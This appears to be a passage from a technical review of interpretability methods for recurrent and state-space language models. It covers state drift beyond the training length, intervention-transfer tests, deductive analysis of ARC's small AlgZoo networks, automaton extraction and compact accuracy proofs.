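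Whether the role has failed depends on how the researcher worded it. The claim that a channel "carries information from the whole input" is true at 2,000 tokens but false at 16,000, while the claim that it "carries information from the last 2,000 tokens" fits the shorter text equally well and may still be true of the longer one. A researcher who tests only up to the training length can't tell the two claims apart.

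Ye and colleagues pick out global channels automatically by testing whether the share of the first token that survives at the training length exceeds a threshold. They chose the threshold for each model by its benchmark accuracy, which gave 0.05 for a Mamba-2 model, 0.00001 for the hybrid model Zamba2 and $10^{-30}$ for a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba. At $10^{-30}$, a channel can count as global even if practically nothing of the first token survives. The selected channels are therefore useful to modify, but they don't all cover the whole input.

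Their remedy makes global channels skip tokens with small step sizes, so that the total decay over a long text matches that over a training sequence. This raised the 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba's average accuracy on a set of long-text tasks from 8.4% to 17.3%. An earlier method that removed tokens from all channels reached 13.4%. That comparison supports the idea that global channels should be treated separately, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

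Ye and colleagues therefore blame too much forgetting, whereas Chen and colleagues think the model forgets too little. Both can be right about different parts of a model, since some channels decay quickly and others hardly at all. The success of skipping tokens doesn't show which explanation is right, because skipping a token avoids both the decay of old content and the addition of new content that could interfere with it.

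### Work from 2026 on hybrid and linear-attention models

Many newer designs combine recurrent layers with attention layers. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) compares an attention model, a hybrid and a recurrent model, Mamba, all near-perfect at finding a hidden item within their training length of 1,024 tokens. At 2,000 tokens, the attention model succeeded 12% of the time, the hybrid 53% and Mamba 76%. At 16,000, the attention model scored 0% and Mamba 22%. The paper points out that at longer lengths attention layers receive position codes they were not trained on, while a recurrent state has none. Mamba's decline shows that having no position codes does not guarantee success at every length.

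*Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) makes a related comparison at three sizes between 376 million and 1 billion parameters. It finds that hybrids work better on long inputs when they pair attention layers that have no position encodings with layers, such as gated linear attention, that track position in another way.

A recurrent head's role is harder to test in hybrid models, which also have attention layers. An attention layer can retrieve information directly from the original token, so the output may stay correct after the recurrent head has lost that information. A researcher would have to block attention to the token to find out whether the head still stores that information.

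Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SpectralShift*, come closer to individual units by counting heads in Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. They counted the heads in which at least one direction of the state retains 37% or more of its content over a given distance. In a model without attention layers, 18 heads met this threshold over 6,535 tokens and 15 over 26,195. Rescaling the weights that control forgetting raised these counts to 22 and 19, and the average retrieval score rose from 8.6 to 32.9 at the shorter length and from 10.1 to 30.5 at the longer one. The counts do not show whether the 15 heads were among the original 18, or what any of them stored.

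*Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested units of large recurrent models more directly, by intervening on them. Two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters read a person's name and then had to find that person's number in a phonebook. Accuracy fell as the phonebook grew, but much less if the word "target" marked the right entry. The researchers then copied the step sizes for the number's ten digits from a marked run into an unmarked one. This raised accuracy to nearly the level of marked runs, and the reverse swap lowered it to the level of unmarked runs.

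They also found that without the mark, the model needed nearly ten layers to recognise the entry as relevant, and by then several layers had failed to store it properly. A model can therefore do worse on longer inputs for reasons other than unfamiliar states. The study does not compare results before and after the training length, but its swap would suit that comparison.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) reports interventions beyond the trained range, but in a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly, much as a recurrent model applies the same rule at every step. The model had trained on chains of up to 11 links. On 64 chains of 14 links, replacing its internal state at position 12 changed the next decoded item to the intended one in 56% of cases. The internal state evidently still affected the result beyond the training limit, though not reliably in the intended way.

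### A test on both sides of the change

Published work on long inputs mostly measures perplexity, retrieval accuracy and the reach of channels. It seldom tests whether a head that does a specific job at early positions still does it at late ones. The methods above can be combined to test this.

The researcher starts by plotting the mean and standard deviation of each head's state by position. Every text in the sample should be long enough to reach the last position. Otherwise the later averages come only from long documents, which may differ in style. Long documents are scarce. Chen and colleagues excluded texts shorter than 4,000 tokens, which removed about 97.6% of their corpus. Joining short texts gives more data, but some heads may respond to the change of topic between texts.

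Each head needs its own plot because a few heads can dominate the total. A few channels can also dominate a head. In one of the unstable heads that Chen and colleagues examined, a few outlying channels caused most of the growth.

The next step is to find where each head's state leaves its trained range. One could record the size of the state at all positions up to the training length and take the range that contains the middle 98% of values. If nothing changes at later positions, about 2% of the values there will fall outside this range. A head with 20% outside has clearly changed. This check can miss unfamiliar combinations of individually normal values, which may have caused the matched noise to fail in the largest model.

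The change need not come exactly at the training length. Lu and colleagues measured the largest state norm, a measure of overall size, in a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters:

| Tokens | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical texts | 131 | 175 | 893 | 1,331 | 1,142 | 1,131 | 1,158 |
| Books | 159 | 161 | 166 | 876 | 1,241 | 1,202 | 1,243 |

The jump came between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens for mathematical texts, but between 4,000 and 8,000 for books. A role tested only on books at 4,000 tokens might seem to hold beyond the training length because the state had not changed yet. Chen and colleagues give the training length of the official Mamba-2 models as 8,000 tokens, but Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, and Ye and colleagues, both give about 2,000. The early jumps in the table fit the lower figure better.

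The transfer test then applies the original intervention to the original heads on both sides of the jump. Suppose certain heads hold the number of a sentence's subject. The researcher places "the boys near the car greet" after 500, 1,900, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens of unrelated text. Just before the verb, the researcher replaces the heads' state with the state from a run with "the boy". If the role holds, the model should prefer "greets". The distance between subject and verb is the same every time, so only the sentence's position varies. Putting the subject at the start of a long text and the verb at the end would instead test how long the heads can hold the information.

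If the swap works early and fails late, and the model still chooses the right verb without the swap, the results fall under the outcomes described for the transfer and refit tests. In a purely recurrent model, the test sentence and the weights are the same at both positions, so the difference must come from the state left by the earlier text. To trace it, the researcher can find the heads that left their trained range and reset them, just before the test sentence, to their values from the 500-token run. If the swap then works again, the drift in those heads caused the failure. For comparison, the researcher can reset an equal number of stable heads.

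Finally, the researcher repeats the test on a copy of the model trained for 500 more steps with State Passing. A second copy should get 500 ordinary training steps that start from zero states, to separate the effect of the starting states from that of extra training. Both copies begin with the original weights, so the heads keep their numbers, but their roles may still shift. The swap must therefore work at 500 tokens in each copy before the researcher can interpret results at later positions. If it also works at 16,000 tokens only in the State Passing copy, unfamiliar states probably caused the original failure. If that copy chooses the right verb at 16,000 tokens but the swap no longer has any effect there, other heads may have taken over the role, and the researcher can look for them with a refit test.

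The same procedure would work for the GRU in the worked case, but the plot would need to show how many neurons are near −1 or 1. The neurons' values can't go past those limits, which also restricts how far they can count, so a change may appear as more neurons stuck there instead of a larger state.

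## Checking all inputs instead of a sample

All the tests so far run a model on some inputs and draw conclusions about others. If a network is small enough, a researcher can instead use its weights to work out what it does on rare inputs as well as common ones.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) compares the two kinds of evidence with an example. A network receives $n$ bits, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then tries 100 inputs, and the network outputs 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimated average of 1, on the assumption that the 100 inputs are representative. The deductive estimate is $100/2^n$, or about 0.0001 for 20 bits, because it uses the known outputs for those 100 inputs and 0 for all others until an argument from the weights justifies a change.

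If the 100 inputs were drawn at random, the sampled estimate is almost certainly closer to the truth. This reasoning doesn't apply to Lee and colleagues' 50 tokens, which they chose by frequency.

Deduction is most useful for rare failures. Suppose a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. All three occur together once in $10^{18}$ runs, which is too rare to observe, but a few million runs are enough to estimate each condition's probability separately. This works only if the researcher knows from the network's structure that the conditions are independent.

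### A two-neuron network, step by step

ARC's *AlgZoo*, which Jacob Hilton posted in January 2026, presents a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. Some are recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. They update their hidden state by

$$h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t)$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with 0. After the last number, the network computes a score for each position from the hidden state.

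The smallest of these has two neurons and ten weights. It reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC also built a version by hand in which every weight is 1 or −1. After reading $x_0$, its neurons hold $\text{ReLU}(x_0)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x_0)$. The first minus the second is always $x_0$, so after reading $x_1$ they hold

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$$

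For the inputs 3 and 5, the two neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number, and 2 and 0 after the second. If the first neuron is positive after the second number, $x_1$ is larger and the output weights favour the position of $x_0$. The opposite holds if the second neuron is positive. The network is therefore correct for every pair of different numbers.

The trained network's weights have the same signs but different sizes. ARC showed that the difference between its two scores always has the form $a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and depend on which neurons are active. If only one neuron is active at the end, the answer is always right. Both neurons are active only when the two numbers have the same sign and are not too far apart. Then $a_0$ and $a_1$ differ by only about 1 part in 2,048, so the network can be wrong only if the two numbers are almost equal, such as 1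 and 1.0003.

This also gives the error rate. ARC's inputs are pairs of independent normally distributed numbers. Plotted as points, they are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The wrong answers fill two thin wedges beside the line $x_0 = x_1$, with a combined angle of about $1/2048$ radians. Their share of the full circle is

$$\frac{1/2048}{2\pi} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

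which is very close to the measured error rate. A test on 1,000 random pairs would probably find no errors, and the rule of three would then only put the rate below 0.3%. The deduction gives the rate itself and shows which inputs cause the errors.

ARC checks whether an explanation is complete by counting its *surprise* in bits. A check that could equally have gone either way adds one bit. Here, the signs and sizes of the weights add 14 bits, comparing $a_0$ with $a_1$ where one neuron is active adds 4, and their near-equality where both are active adds 22. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select its weights, and thinks the 40 bits here plausibly meet that standard.

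### What remains unexplained with four and sixteen neurons

The number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the list, so checking each one soon becomes impractical. The next network has four neurons and 32 weights, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to treat many cases together. This method estimates the network's accuracy roughly as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation, and ARC believes it "more-or-less" understands the network. ARC also built an improved version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

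The sixteen-neuron network has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC could describe five of its neurons. Two of them, called $a$ and $b$ here, keep track of the largest number so far:

$$a_{t+1} \approx \text{ReLU}(a_t + b_t), \qquad b_{t+1} \approx \text{ReLU}(x_t - a_t - b_t)$$

After the inputs 3, 1 and 5, $a$ is 3, the largest number before the latest one, and $b$ is 2, the amount by which the latest number exceeds $a$. Their sum is the largest number so far, or 0 if all the numbers are negative. If this is true at one step, the equations make it true at the next, so it holds at every position. A transfer test can only show this for the positions it includes.

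However, the trained weights only approximate these equations. If the weights in the first equation were 0.99 instead of 1, a stored maximum would gradually fade, like the value of a GRU neuron with an update gate of 0.99. A proof for late positions would have to bound such errors, which ARC's analysis doesn't do.

Some of the other neurons compute the maximum with one recent number left out. If that number was the largest, the result is the second-largest number; otherwise, the maximum stays the same. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its hand-built network. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to find a deductive estimate for this network that is as good as sampling. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical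 mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described such models as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

Researchers have made more progress on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the means, covariances and higher-order statistics of neuron values layer by layer, without running any inputs. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method beat sampling by a factor of over 100 in some cases, and its advantage was larger for rarer events. However, these networks are untrained and not recurrent, and the method works less well with many layers. A recurrent network that runs for 40 steps resembles a 40-layer network with the same weights in every layer, so late positions would probably be difficult for this method too.

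### Describing a network as a finite automaton

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states. Each input symbol moves it from one state to another, and it accepts a string if it finishes in a state marked "accept". Two states are enough to check whether a string contains an even number of 1s. If a recurrent network behaves exactly like a small automaton, a researcher can inspect all of its behaviour on strings of any length.

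*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) searches for such an automaton by comparing two descriptions of the network. The existing algorithm L* produces the first by running the network on chosen strings and building the smallest automaton that fits the results. The second divides the space of hidden states into regions and treats each region as one state. It starts with a single region.

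The program explores both descriptions in parallel until they conflict, then runs the network on the strings involved. If the automaton is wrong about one of them, L* uses that string as a counterexample to revise the automaton. Otherwise, a region has merged hidden states that behave differently, so the program splits it. It repeats this until the two descriptions agree or time runs out. Even agreement doesn't prove that the automaton matches the network, because both descriptions could be wrong about the same string.

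The search exposed errors in an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network had classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, but the program soon found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The test strings came from the same generator as the training strings, so the test could easily miss the kinds of input that were missing from training.

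In another experiment, a GRU had correctly classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings of letters and brackets. Each automaton that L* proposed handled brackets nested up to some depth, and the next counterexample usually went one level deeper. The search reached depth 8, while random sampling reached depth 2, and it found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted. A similar search could help with longer positions, since it looks for where a description of the network stops working.

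The method works best when the network behaves like a small automaton. In 36 of 54 experiments on random languages, it recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on. For the email network, it ran out of time after producing a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

The largest alphabet in these experiments had 38 symbols. An automaton for the GRU in the worked case would need a separate state for each combination of a token that might be waiting and a number of steps left. With 20,000 tokens and up to 20 steps, that makes 400,000 states. Each state would need a transition for each of the 20,000 next tokens, or 8 billion transitions overall.

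### Proofs of accuracy, short and long

A researcher can also prove a minimum accuracy without describing everything the network does. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running all $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs is feasible and gives the exact accuracy, but the computation required multiplies by 64 with each additional number in the input.

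Shorter proofs use an explanation of how the model works. These transformers give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. Gross and colleagues used this structure to prove that if the model is right on certain related sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the full sequence, which leaves far fewer cases to check. The shortest proofs also avoid checking every combination of three numbers. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

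| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Avoid going through all triples | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row. Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they assume worst-case behavior for every part of the model they don't explain. Gross and colleagues found that guarantees were tighter when the explanation matched the model more closely, so the gap between guaranteed and actual accuracy also measures how good the explanation is.

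Examining the weights also revealed a weakness that a sample could easily miss. The copying step clearly favoured the right number whenever that number was about 7 or higher, but not for all smaller numbers. The largest of the four numbers is below 7 in only about 1 in 7,000 sequences, or $(7/64)^4$. A random sample of 1,000 sequences would probably include none of these, but checking the copying step for each of the 64 numbers covers them all.

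Longer sequences pose a particular problem for proofs about recurrent models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) bounds the error of an explanation from layer to layer, and the same reasoning applies from step to step:

$$\varepsilon_t \le K\varepsilon_{t-1} + \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the largest possible error in any neuron's value at step $t$, $K$ is the largest factor by which one step can multiply an existing error, and $\delta$ is the new error that each step adds. With $K = 1.2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is 0.49 after 13 steps and 73 after 40. A GRU neuron's value always lies between −1 and 1, so an error bound of 73 is useless. A role might therefore be provable at position 13 but not at position 40, even if it holds at both.

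Until recently, researchers had to write each compact proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how to derive one from a crosscoder, a separate network trained to break down a model's internal values into features across many layers. The method gives useful bounds within single layers but none for a whole model, and is not yet practical for large models. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automatically finds circuits that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs, but its experiments are on vision models.

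### What researchers can borrow for a 20,000-word GRU

The GRU in the worked case can't be checked on every input, because each input includes a line of text before the request, and there are about $10^{43}$ possible lines of ten tokens. But there are only 400,000 possible requests (20,000 tokens times 20 positions). For a GRU with 500 neurons and embeddings of the same size, running all the requests after one fixed line would take roughly $10^{14}$ operations, about as many as running every input in the study by Gross and colleagues. A researcher could therefore test every request with each of a few dozen lines, sampling only the lines.

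If the common tokens share a set of counting neurons, the researcher can repeat these runs with the intervention to complete the transfer test for every token and position. This wouldn't work for storing neurons, which may differ from token to token.

Some checks need only the weights. In the GRU equations, token $v$ adds $W_z x_v$ to the inputs of the update gates, and one matrix multiplication computes this for the whole vocabulary. If "isthmus" pushes the gates of the counting neurons much further than any common token does, it is a good candidate for an intervention. The effect also depends on the hidden state, so this check can only suggest where a role might fail.

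A directed search looks for the inputs on which the stated role makes its worst prediction. Take the earlier prediction that setting the counting neurons back by two steps delays the token by two steps. For token $v$, position $T$ and preceding line $\ell$, the size of the failure is

$$\text{gap}(v, T, \ell) = 1 - P(v \text{ appears at position } T+2 \text{ after the intervention})$$

The researcher computes this gap for every request that the model gets right without intervention and keeps the 100 requests with the largest gaps. For each of these, a program changes the preceding line one word at a time and keeps any change that widens the gap, as long as the model still gets the original request right.

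Finally, the researcher tests the same requests on new lines. If the intervention fails for "isthmus" at position 12 on most of them, the role doesn't hold for that request. If it fails only on the altered line, the cause is probably something unusual about that line. Either result is a counterexample to a claim that covers all inputs, but the share of failures among requests chosen this way doesn't estimate how often the role fails.

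A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that there are none. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) shows how much the results of a search can differ from what can be guaranteed. It studies networks trained to break a language model's internal values into readable features. Changing one word to a synonym was enough to replace many of the 20 strongest features. Such an attack shows that the features can change at least that much, whereas formal verification limits how much they can change under any substitution in a defined set. For one layer of GPT-2, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay. Verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff checked each layer separately.
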